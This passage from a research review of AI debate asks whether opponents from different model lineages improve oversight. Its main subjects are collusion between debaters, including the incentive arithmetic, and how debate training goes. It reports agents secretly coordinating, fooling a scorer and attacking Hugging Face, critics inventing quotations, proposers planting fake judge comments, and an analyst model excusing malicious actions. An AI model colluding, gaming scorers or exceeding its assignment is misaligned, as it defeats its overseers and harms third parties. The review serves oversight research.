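Mixing models beat the strongest group in three of Zhang and colleagues' four comparisons but in only one of Li and colleagues' six. These results conflict less than the counts suggest. Two of the four losses in Li and colleagues' comparisons were only 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much when each average covers three benchmarks of about 500 questions. Li and colleagues also identified the strongest group from its results on the test itself, which a developer could not do in advance.

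The two studies also mixed models with different strengths. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the Llama group led by 10 points on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, while the GPT-4o-mini group led by 18 points on competition mathematics. The mixed Society of Minds group came within about one point of the better group on MMLU and about four points on mathematics. Its average across all the benchmarks was 76.7%, compared with 75.8% for picking the better single-model group on each benchmark. Mixing therefore improved the average, although a single model with a better prompt could match it.

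Zhang and colleagues also sorted questions by which single-model group could solve them. Much of the mixed group's gain came from questions that only one single-model group could solve. When neither could solve a question, the mixed group usually failed too.

### How a group can beat its average and lose to its best member

A small calculation explains why the two baselines give such different impressions. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and take a majority vote, and their errors are independent. The best model is right with probability b, and each of the other two with probability p. The vote differs from the best model's answer only when the other two both disagree with it. This corrects an error with probability (1−b)p² and creates one with probability b(1−p)². The vote therefore beats the best model only if

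p/(1−p) > √(b/(1−b)).

Suppose three models with independent errors decide by majority vote. If the best model is right 90% of the time and the other two are equally accurate, those two must each be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to be more accurate than the best model alone. If they are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is 10 points better than the three models' average of 76.7% but 3 points worse than the best model. If they are each right 80% of the time, the vote is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than any of the three alone. If the weaker models tend to fail on the same questions as the best one, they will correct it less often than this calculation implies.

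A discussion can do better than a vote if the best model persuades the others. Something like this may have happened in Li and colleagues' tests on image questions, where mixed groups using LLM Debate scored 61.9% even though the weakest model in the pool scored only 29.3% in a group made up only of that model. But models can also persuade each other of wrong answers. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65% of the failures to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions. In another 17%, an agent gave the right answer during the debate but the final step missed it.

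### Is it the debate or the mixture that helps?

A mixed group might do well only because it pools answers from several models, whether or not they talk to each other. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested this with 80 teams of three small open models. No team had two models that shared both a developer and a generation. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. As a control, the researchers took a majority vote over nine independent answers, three from each model in the team.

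Voting scored slightly higher than debate over four benchmarks, at 89.4% compared with 88.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, the difference was 0.93 points. Debate also used far more text, because every model had to reread the others' answers.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that pooling the models helped, but discussion added nothing. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models debating questions from a knowledge benchmark beat its best member by at least 10 points. In those cases, debate improved on the best member by an average of 13.5 points, but voting improved on it by 16.4. They also found that a team's accuracy rose with its members' skill, and that using a wider range of model families gave no extra benefit.

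One result hints that stronger models might make better use of debate. Teams made up entirely of the strongest models scored 93.7% with debate and 93.2% with voting, and this was the only team composition for which debate was significantly better. Debate trailed voting by the most, 2.9 points, in teams of one middling and two weak models. Even the strongest models tested were small open models, so this is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

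When the majority was wrong in the first round, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model. This is consistent with different models catching each other's errors. However, a wrong majority in a mixed team may be two weak models outvoting a strong one, whereas a wrong majority among copies is more likely to mean that the question is hard for all of them. Showing that lineage was responsible would require comparing equally skilled models on equally hard questions.

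Simpler ways of creating variety did no better. Varying the randomness with which copies of a model chose their words made almost no difference to a vote. Giving the copies different personalities through prompts lowered accuracy. Most of the harm came from having to play a role, since three nearly identical personalities did more harm than three very different ones. On commonsense questions, the nearly identical set scored 7.3 points lower than a debate without personalities.

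### What carries over to judged debate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, offer a mathematical model that separates two things happening in a consensus debate. An agent moves towards the answers it reads, and it also forms its own criticism of them. Let p be the agent's belief in the correct answer and p̄ the average belief of the n agents it reads. In this model, the expected change in p over one round is

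[δ + w·n·(p̄ − p)] / T,

where w is the weight that the agent gives to each answer it reads. The quantity δ measures how far its own criticism favours the correct answer beyond what it already believed, and T is the total weight of its old and new evidence.

Liu and colleagues then assume that p̄ equals p, which is reasonable for copies of one model. The second term disappears, so discussion improves an agent's expected answer only if δ is positive. In a mixed group the second term remains, improving weaker agents' expected answers and worsening those of stronger agents. If all agents read one another and carry equal weight, these changes cancel out across the group. Different models may therefore appear to learn a lot from each other even though the group's average belief improves only through criticism.

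In the disagreement-resolution experiment, GPT-4o switched to Claude's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, while Claude switched to GPT-4o's in 46%. The judge then accepted nearly every answer the two agreed on. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Claude dominated the pair's performance.

Judged debate rewards each side for criticism and, when the rules forbid concessions, removes the pull towards agreement. A debater who alone has the right answer can win without first persuading a majority. Results from consensus debate may therefore understate what a different opponent could contribute to judged debate. They may also overstate it, because a debater who wins by convincing a judge has reason to hide weaknesses and attack true answers, while agents who revise towards each other do not. Groups with a hostile member are closer to judged debate in this respect, but they raise separate questions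 about how many critics to use.

The evidence about what each model knows carries over best to debates with a judge. If a second model can answer questions that the first gets wrong, it may have the knowledge to challenge those wrong answers. Experiments have yet to test whether it would do so and whether the judge would believe it.

Of the methods in the table, Li and colleagues' adversarial method is the closest to judged debate, though it creates opposition through instructions rather than rewards. Mixing models improved its results on image questions and worsened them on text questions by almost the same amount. Zhang and colleagues left this method out of their mixed-model experiments because its roles were unbalanced and it performed poorly.

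Liu and colleagues' training results also suggest that a model can learn to criticize solutions without a different partner. They showed a model two of its own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. They then tested groups of five copies on four mathematics benchmarks. With ordinary training, a round of discussion lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 54.2%, obtained by voting on first answers, to 53.6%. With self-debate training, discussion raised the score from 56.7% to 61.6%. But the rewards required a known correct answer, which isn't available when debate has to supervise a stronger system.

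### When the judge is related to one debater

When different models debate, the judge may be related to only one of them, which can't happen in a debate between copies. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models like themselves when grading. If a debate judge also favours the debater it is related to, a mixed pair could appear to help or hurt accuracy for that reason alone.

In Jiang and colleagues' first pair, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was related to one of the debaters, GPT-4o. Their data allow a rough estimate of how often the judge was right when each debater had the correct answer. In the original GPQA sample, Claude had the correct answer in 60.3% of debates, and the judge was right in 63.9%. In a balanced sample, where each debater was right about half the time, the judge's accuracy fell to 56.5%. Both results are consistent with the judge being right in about 92% of debates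 where Claude had the correct answer, but in only 21% of those where GPT-4o did. The same calculation for SuperGPQA gives 95% and 8%.

This judge strongly favoured Claude over the debater from its own model family. Gemma, which was related to neither debater, also favoured Claude, with rates of about 75% and 12% on GPQA. The estimates are crude, and the method gives an impossible negative rate for GPT-4o-mini on Humanity's Last Exam. They still suggest that any family preference was much weaker than whatever made Claude convincing. That may have been Claude's greater skill, but a preference for its writing style would produce the same numbers.

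A study's conclusion can also depend on which company developed the judge, even when no debater is related to the judge. Ferreira and colleagues had models write short biographies and used three judge models to check the claims in them. Two OpenAI judges of very different size agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their agreement with a Google judge was only about 0.57. Assigning personalities to the writers lowered accuracy by 7.4 points when the Google judge checked the claims, but had no significant effect with either OpenAI judge. This shows that judges from the same developer share tendencies, though not that they favour related models, and it is a good reason to use judges from more than one company.

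### How to test a different opponent fairly

A fair test would change only the opponent's lineage. In the simplest design, two models, A and B, each serve as proposer and as critic, against a copy of themselves and against each other. All four pairings use the same questions. The numbers below are invented and show the share of proposals that the judge assesses correctly.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
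|---|---|---|
| Proposer A | 70% | 76% |
| Proposer B | 72% | 74% |

Someone who tested only proposer A would conclude that a different critic adds 6 points. But for proposer B, a different critic costs 2 points. The average effect of being different is therefore 2 points, and most of the apparent gain arose because B is the better critic for either proposer. In symbols, with S(P, C) for the score of proposer P with critic C, the effect is

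D = [S(A, B) − S(A, A) + S(B, A) − S(B, B)] / 2.

This cancels differences in skill only if their effects simply add. A much stronger debater may overwhelm the other, so A and B should also be about equally good at answering the questions and at finding errors that researchers have planted in solutions. If the debaters defend assigned answers instead, each model should defend each answer once. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a model won because it argued better or because it was assigned the right answer.

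The questions need to include ones that both models get wrong, because a copy and a different model may find different faults in the same wrong answer. The transcripts also have to fit within the length of text a model can read. Ferreira and colleagues found that some long debates exceeded this limit without warning and left the models no room to answer. In their comparison of debate and voting among copies, debate scored 1.84 points lower than voting before they corrected this and 0.06 points lower afterwards.

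An effect of 2 points is also easy to miss. If each pairing judges 2,000 proposals and the results are independent, D has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. Using the same questions for every pairing should reduce the margin somewhat, but a few hundred questions would probably still be too few to detect the effect.

The main judge should come from a third developer. To measure how sharing a model family with a debater affects verdicts, researchers could give the same transcripts to two more judges of similar ability, one from A's family and one from B's. If each judge picks the debater from its own family more often than the other judge picks that debater, whichever debater is right, the arguments can't explain the difference, because both judges read the same ones.

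## Does using different models stop debaters from colluding?

The experiments on mixed debates assumed that a debater who sees an error will mention it. If a critic has a reason to keep quiet, its extra knowledge won't help the judge. Using different models might make collusion harder, because each debater would be less able to predict the other and less likely to share its goals. Whether that is enough to prevent collusion depends on what the debaters stand to gain from it.

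### Why opposed rewards don't rule out collusion

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that without opposed rewards, each debater could gain by overlooking the other's faults in return for the same favour. Zero-sum rewards remove this incentive if the debaters care only about reward. This holds even over repeated debates, because taking turns to win would give each debater half the wins, which is what equally matched debaters would average by debating honestly.

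Debaters can again gain from colluding if they also care about something outside the game. For example, training might leave a model with a goal that depends on people believing a particular false conclusion. If two debaters have such goals, each can give up a win it cares little about in return for getting an answer it cares a lot about past the other. Their rewards still add up to the same total, but both get more of what they want.

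Debaters with opposed scores can still share preferences about other outcomes, which can give them a reason to collude. For example, two systems might each want sole control of the same resource, but both prefer an even chance of getting it to a verdict that leads their developers to shut both down.

The judge cannot treat agreement as a sign of collusion, because the rules Irving and colleagues proposed let two honest debaters defend the same answer.

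### What a favour has to be worth

Here is an illustration with invented quantities. Debater A is the critic and has found a flaw in B's answer. Exposing it earns A a reward of r. If A keeps quiet, B may return the favour in a later debate by letting through an answer that A wants the judge to accept. A values this at V, on the same scale as r, and gets it only if B reciprocates, which has probability p. On average, silence is worth pV, so it pays when

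pV > r.

If A is certain that B will reciprocate (p = 1), A does better by staying silent once V exceeds r. If p is 0.25, V has to exceed 4r.

If B remembers the earlier debate, it can reciprocate what A did, however either model was trained. Developers can prevent this by starting every debate with a blank memory. B then has no record of what A did, and A has to predict how B will behave.

A debater can predict its opponent most easily when the opponent is a copy of itself. The case for a high p assumes that the same weights, facing the same kind of choice, will choose the same way, so A can treat its own decision to keep quiet as evidence that B will too. This is a strong assumption, because the debaters receive different prompts, read different text and choose their words partly at random. It can also count against collusion, because if training has made the shared weights expose flaws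 reliably, A should expect B to expose them too.

A model with different training is probably harder to predict, which lowers p, the chance that it will return a favour. The returned favour therefore has to be worth more to make collusion worthwhile. The incentive to collude remains, because using a different model doesn't limit V, the value of that favour.

Using different models may also reduce the chance that both debaters have goals that make collusion attractive. If 10% of models had such goals, two copies of a model would both have them 10% of the time, while two models with independent goals would both have them only 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula for joint misses would give 5.5%. Full independence is unlikely because developers use similar data and methods.

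A critic that wants the false answer accepted can sabotage the debate just by staying silent. It doesn't need a favour in return, so p no longer matters. In this case, a critic from a different lineage helps only if it doesn't share the proposer's goal.

### Would capable systems cooperate anyway?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can organise even superintelligent systems so that collusion fails. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later adaptation of the argument, lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. A debate between two models meets only some of them, and changing the second model's lineage affects only two.

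| Condition that disrupts collusion | Two copies | Models from two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems have to take part | No | No |
| One defector ruins the plan | Yes, if the judge understands the objection | Same |
| The systems have different histories and objectives | Opposed roles only | Opposed roles and partly different training |
| Communication is limited | No, each reads the other's arguments | Same |
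| Each decision is a single move, and others see little of it | Partly, if developers erase memory between debates | Same |
| The systems don't share knowledge of their situation | No | Slightly, though both have learned from much of the same public text |

Drexler also argues that these conditions fit ordinary engineering practice. Developers who want good answers will use varied systems to propose them and varied critics to find faults, and any one of these critics might disrupt collusion. To get stable results, developers will apply a fixed model to each problem without any memory of earlier ones. On this view, a group of systems can be trustworthy even if no individual system is.

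Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejected this in a public exchange with Drexler. He asked readers to imagine twenty systems, all far more capable than people, that would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. He thought it arrogant to expect that people could get them to choose betrayal. Each system could consider the different systems it might be facing and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. In the illustration above, "enough" means that p is greater than r/V.

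This argument applies even to systems that aren't copies of each other and don't have similar goals. Yudkowsky said it only requires that their goals not be exact opposites, and he doubted that anyone could deliberately produce exact opposites with current training methods.

Drexler replied that he was claiming that *some* arrangements of highly capable systems would not collude. Examples of arrangements that fail don't refute this, and he wanted something closer to a theorem before anyone dismissed the approach. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could achieve before stronger ones appeared.

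Yudkowsky is right that debaters with opposed roles could still both gain from a trade, but that doesn't mean they will manage to make one. Each debater must have a goal that extends beyond the debate, recognise that this debate matters to that goal, and predict an unfamiliar opponent well enough to risk losing reward. His argument is most convincing for systems far more capable than people, which would presumably be good at all of this, but the safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman.

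Drexler's claim is too weak to settle a developer's decision, because a particular pair of models may collude even if some other arrangement resists collusion. A developer also can't tell from his list how much diversity is enough. If more capable models are also better at predicting unfamiliar ones, a difference in lineage will lower p less as capability grows.

The two sides disagree less about copies. A critic of Drexler's proposal objected that copies may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler answered that, for some purposes, designers must count several copies as one source of information, and that roles such as proposer and critic often call for systems that are not copies. He also suggested measures that could work on copies, such as limiting communication and rerunning a system from a saved state under different conditions to see how it behaves.

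### Two debaters or twenty?

Another participant thought Drexler's argument held for large, carefully designed groups but not for debate. He expected the probability of collusion in an unconstrained two-player game to approach 1 as the players became superintelligent.

The same inequality shows why the number of systems matters. Suppose each of the other systems keeps quiet with probability 0.8, and the plan fails if any one of them speaks up. With one other system, keeping quiet is the better choice when V exceeds 1.25r. With nineteen others that choose independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%, so V has to exceed roughly 69r.

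This result depends mostly on the models choosing independently. If the nineteen are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that all of them keep quiet is still 80%, and the extra eighteen don't lower it. A large group could therefore be much safer than a pair if its models are different, but might be no safer if they are copies. Using two different models helps somewhat, but two are too few for the benefit to multiply.

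This supports the commenter's distinction between pairs and groups, but not his prediction that collusion becomes nearly certain. He was describing a game without constraints, whereas developers of a debate can erase memory, withhold information about the opponent and, most importantly, train the critic.

### Training critics to expose flaws

Instead of using different models, developers can test whether the critic is holding back, an approach that applies even when both debaters have the same weights. A critic that withholds a valid objection earns less reward than it would by raising it. If developers can show that no untried strategy would earn the critic much more, they have evidence that it isn't withholding objections. Buhl and colleagues call such evidence an exploration guarantee. To get it, developers only have to compare the reward a model gets with the reward it could get, without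 defining scheming or discovering the model's goals.

Nobody yet has a dependable way to do this. Apart from training one debater further against a fixed opponent, Buhl and colleagues suggest several lines of research:

- training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- taking many samples from a trusted model and using the best ones to estimate what the debater should be able to achieve;
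- studying a model's internal workings, or how its behaviour responds to small changes, for signs that it is avoiding a strategy;
- deliberately creating models that hold back, to find out which countermeasures work on them.

They strongly expect that developers will need new methods for looking inside models, and they call the missing guarantee a major gap in their safety case.

A model of another lineage could help with the second of these methods without taking part in the debate. Suppose that this model is trusted but weaker than the critic, and finds a certain flaw in only 5% of attempts. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of finding the flaw at least once. If the judge accepts that objection and the critic never raises it, the developers know that the critic is missing out on reward. They don't know whether it is colluding or has a blind spot, but they can use the objection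 in further training.

Exploration guarantees depend on the judge rewarding debaters accurately. If the judge shares the proposer's mistake and so dismisses a correct objection, the critic loses nothing by keeping quiet. In the illustration, r falls to zero, so any favour is worth accepting. The judge might also collude. In the safety case, an AI model imitates human judges, and Buhl and colleagues consider the possibility that it colludes with the debaters by misrepresenting the human judges' views. They hope to rule this out with tests showing that the judge model isn't capable of it.

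Coordination is also a risk after training. Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical research agent works in a datacentre that developers reset after each run, so that small acts of sabotage can't build up. But they note that separate runs might coordinate without messages, because they share one underlying system and each can work out what the others will do. The argument about copies therefore also applies to many runs of one agent. Alternating between models of different lineages might make such coordination harder, though Buhl and colleagues don't propose it.

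In an August 2026 blog post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the risk of collusion depends on when debate training begins. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Systems that are already misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend, could easily collude to fool the judge. Debate training instead starts with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and is meant to prevent collusion "locally". This presumably means that training corrects each small move towards going easy on the opponent before it develops into lasting collusion.

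Training could discourage collusion even when the proposer and critic have the same weights. Kenton and colleagues sometimes hold the proposer's solution fixed and sample several independent critiques of it. A critique that exposes a real flaw and convinces the judge gets a higher reward than a lenient one, so training makes the critic more likely to expose flaws. For systems already in use, their blog post recommends training the models for debate first and then occasionally running full debates to catch bad behaviour.

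The evidence for this argument is encouraging but indirect. Debate training reduced reward hacking, and the critics it produced were too aggressive rather than too lenient, often declaring that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. A debater protecting its partner would probably not behave this way. But an aggressive critic can still leave out the real flaw and complain about something else. The argument also assumes that the models have no inclination to collude when training starts, which is hard to verify. Using a different model as the opponent is most valuable where that assumption is doubtful, because its goals come from a different training history. Developers can use both remedies, and training may well be more important because it affects the critic's reward for pointing out flaws.

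### What if the systems can plan together but not talk?

Multi-prover interactive proofs, a method from complexity theory, can catch provers that lie even if the provers are identical. A verifier with limited computing power questions two provers, which may agree on any plan beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start.

Suppose two provers, A and B, claim that a map of four countries, each bordering the other three, can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. The claim is false because each country needs its own colour. The verifier picks one of the six borders at random and asks prover A for the colours of the countries on either side. It then asks prover B for the colour of one of those two countries, also chosen at random.

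Whatever the provers plan, B's answers amount to one colouring of the whole map, and at least one border in it has the same colour on both sides. If the verifier asks A about that border, A has to name two different colours to seem truthful, so A contradicts B about at least one of the two countries. The verifier notices if it has asked B about that country. The chance of catching the provers in one round is therefore at least 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. After 60 rounds with fresh random questions, their chance of escaping is at most about 0.5%. If B could tell A which country it had been asked about, they would never be caught.

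Using different provers would not strengthen this guarantee, which depends on keeping the provers from communicating during questioning. Having the same weights would at most let two provers coordinate on a plan perfectly, and the proof already allows for that.

Debate has almost the opposite design to multi-prover proofs. The debaters have opposed rewards, but each reads everything the other writes, because a critic has to see an argument before it can attack it. Developers can still borrow part of the multi-prover idea through cross-examination, which penalises a debater for giving inconsistent answers about the same claim. Buhl and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing power and perfect play, debate with cross-examination can settle any problem in NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is larger than PSPACE. Multi-prover proofs cover exactly the same class.

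The prover–estimator protocol that Buhl and colleagues favour lacks this check on consistency, and they hope future protocols will combine the two. Cross-examination is easiest when the answer is definite, such as a colour on a map. Two honest answers to an open-ended research question may differ without contradicting each other, so the judge would need a way to tell a contradiction from a difference in wording.

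### What the evidence says about lineage

Isolation can also fail in practice, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

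Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The test's creators included these tasks by accident and estimate that they make up about 30–40% of the total. The agents worked together to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group and they tended to help their "peers".

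A collusive critic would need that same willingness to sacrifice its own score. But the agents were not opponents, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. Many also had little to lose, because they couldn't complete their tasks honestly. In the illustration's terms, r was close to zero for them, whereas a critic in a debate gives up real reward by keeping quiet.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The incident therefore shows cooperation among copies and between two models from one developer, but it doesn't show whether another developer's agents would have joined in. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so the tendency isn't unique to OpenAI. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases,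 which might explain their behaviour, though METR did not investigate this. If that training is the cause, agents from different developers might cooperate just as readily, provided that both developers had trained them to work in teams.

A related problem arose in METR's own analysis, which relied on GPT-5.6 Sol because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific instance of Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. Sol's charitable readings may be partly because some of the agents under investigation were the same model, but it might read any agent's transcript just as charitably. Telling which is true would require a comparison with an analyst from another developer.

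The clearest effect of shared lineage appears in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), where a model trained on another's output could pick up the other's traits, even when the output appeared unrelated to them. This generally happened only when the two models had the same or closely matched base models. That is a reason to avoid training a critic on text from a proposer with the same base model, since the critic might inherit the tendencies it is supposed to expose. But the result isn't evidence of collusion, because the models had no joint aim and the traits passed through training, not through one model reading the other's arguments during a debate.

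Neither result shows whether models from the same developer would cooperate against a judge more readily than models from different developers. To test this, researchers could give both debaters a reason to want the judge to accept a particular false answer, then plant flaws in the opponent's answers that each critic reliably finds when working alone. They would record how often the critic raises those flaws when told that its opponent is a copy of itself, another model from the same developer, or a model from a different developer. The answers should be identical in all three cases, so that only their supposed author changes.

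Researchers should also vary what the critic is told about its opponent. A critic can count on a copy to reciprocate only if it identifies its opponent as a copy. If critics withhold flaws in answers labelled as written by a copy but point them out when there is no label, developers could easily reduce collusion by hiding who wrote the answer. That would work less well if models can recognise their own writing, in which case the opponent would have to be a different model.

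## What changes when the opponent has its own weights or is not trained at all?

After choosing a critic model, developers must decide whether to train it and whether that training should also change the proposer. They can train one model in both roles, train two models against each other, or train a proposer against a frozen critic. A critic from a different lineage than the proposer has to be a separate model, so only the last two options work for it.

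### Which weights each reward changes

The proposer's reward, J, is its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − J. Reinforcement-learning algorithms typically sample several responses to the same prompt and make those with above-average rewards more likely. If a model writes four critiques of one solution, and these leave the proposer with seven, six, two and five of the judge's eight votes, the critiques earn 0.125, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.375. Training makes the model more likely to write critiques like the one that earned 0.75 and less likely to write ones like those that earned 0.125 and 0.25.

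When one model plays both roles, this update changes the same weights that write the solutions. The two rewards add up to 1, but they don't cancel, because one acts on solutions and the other on critiques. If g_P is the change that would help the proposer win and g_C the change that would help the critic win, the shared weights move by g_P + g_C. A model that learns to spot sign errors as a critic may then make fewer of them as a proposer. But the two changes can conflict, for example if the proposer gains by sounding certain and the critic by sounding doubtful.

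When the proposer and critic are separate models, the proposer's weights move by g_P and the critic's by g_C. Each can specialise, but neither benefits directly from what the other learns. With a frozen critic, only the proposer's weights move. The critic still influences what the proposer learns, because its attacks affect which solutions win, but it never gets better at attacking.

| | Shared weights | Separate weights | Frozen critic |
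|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | One set, in response to both rewards | Two sets, each in response to its own reward | The proposer's only |
| What the critic can learn | Which attacks persuade the judge, and whatever it learns by solving problems | Which attacks persuade the judge | Nothing |
| Critic from another lineage | Impossible | Possible | Possible, even if developers can't access its weights |
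| Models to train | One | Two | One |
| Particular risk | The roles interfere with each other | One side outgrows the other | The proposer learns to get past this one critic |

### Training one model in both roles

Early attempts to train debaters did little to help judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first significant gain. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model defended assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

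There was little sign that the debaters helped by refuting each other. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time in double consultancy, where neither side sees the other's argument. Verdicts were just as accurate after single-turn debates, which left no room for a reply. But having an opponent did seem to improve what the model learned. The trained debater quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while a model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted less. The debaters' skills also carried over better to a judge they had not trained with. This suggests that even an opponent who refutes nothing can discourage empty arguments, perhaps because such arguments look weak beside better evidence.

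The experiment by Kenton and colleagues used larger models and let the proposer choose its own answer. Their judge alone solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model they trained started slightly below that accuracy but soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% when it trained without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the true answers determined its reward. The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points that the model lost by learning from a weak judge, or about 45%.

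These figures pool three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

They consider it more important that accuracy did not fall after the peak, because developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, declaring its solution correct. It did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts late in training, but it did not develop these tricks.

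To keep the game balanced, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The limits may also leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

They also cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to a quarter of the rate they used without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Debate therefore took longer to reach its peak, and slower training may be part of the reason the judge stayed reliable for longer. It is probably not the whole reason, because the proposer's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held steady. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much slower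 training contributed.

When Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training, they found that the critic improved for roughly the first 25% of the run and the proposer for the first 40%, and that neither showed signs of cycling through strategies. These matches covered only versions up to 5% of training apart, and a critic with a constant win rate may still be adapting to the proposer's new strategies, so the result doesn't establish that developers could freeze the critic at the 25% point and skip the rest of its training.

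### When the critic learns to attack everything

The critic's reward rises whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

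The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply kept the judge reliable for longer and brought accuracy nearly up to that of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The proposer's replies were not especially honest either, and relied partly on capital letters and accusations.

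Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which another team trained a Qwen model to play both proposer and critic on easier mathematics problems. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were correct. When it had a second turn, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, quickly when it was a weak Llama model and more gradually when it was the same Qwen model as the debaters.

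The proposer's accuracy still rose. To see how this is possible, suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a dishonest critic lowers these figures to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions but still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training continues to favour correct solutions. The signal is weaker because the gap has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 20. If the critic reduced both figures to the same level, the proposer would learn nothing about correctness.

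In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they train it only to improve the proposer's first answer. This is reasonable if developers discard the critic after training, but it becomes a problem if they also want to use it to check answers, because it has learned to give the same warning about good and bad ones.

### Giving each side its own weights

Kenton and colleagues mention possible interference between the roles as a limitation of shared weights, but they did not measure how harmful it is. Separate weights would avoid this interference but, as they note, would double the memory needed.

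Developers might be able to separate the roles without doubling the memory. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater with low-rank adapters, which keep a model's original weights fixed and add a small trained correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of the size they used has 2 × 128 × 4,096 numbers, about 6% as many as the matrix itself. A proposer and a critic could share one base model and each have their own adapter. This would reduce interference between the roles, but both would keep the base model's blind spots.

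*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) did use separate weights to test the prover–estimator protocol that Buhl and colleagues favour. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about long stories. The prover split the claim that a certain answer was correct into smaller claims, and the estimator gave each one a probability. After seeing these probabilities, the prover chose one of the smaller claims to split further. At the end, a stronger model such as GPT-5 mini acted as the oracle and decided whether the last claim was true.

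The estimator's penalty was (p − y)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 if the oracle accepted the claim and 0 if not. An estimator can limit this penalty to 0.25 by always answering 0.5. The prover earned rewards for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching the correct answer.

Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior was almost exactly the same as before training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave every claim a probability close to 0.5.

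Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that models can't learn from the protocol's incentives through gradual updates. Their experiment is too small to establish this. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it got at most 20 updates in the smallest model's 100 iterations and about 24 in the largest model's 120. The oracle's verdicts were also unreliable, as Guan and Hou acknowledge, and the models may have been too weak for stories of several thousand words. The experiment does show that separate weights are not enough to make debate training work, but it had no version with shared weights, so it can't show which arrangement is better.

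They recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then freezing it while the prover trains, and finally training both together. A critic could similarly be frozen at first, so that the proposer has a stable opponent before the two begin adapting to each other.

### Does an untrained critic help?

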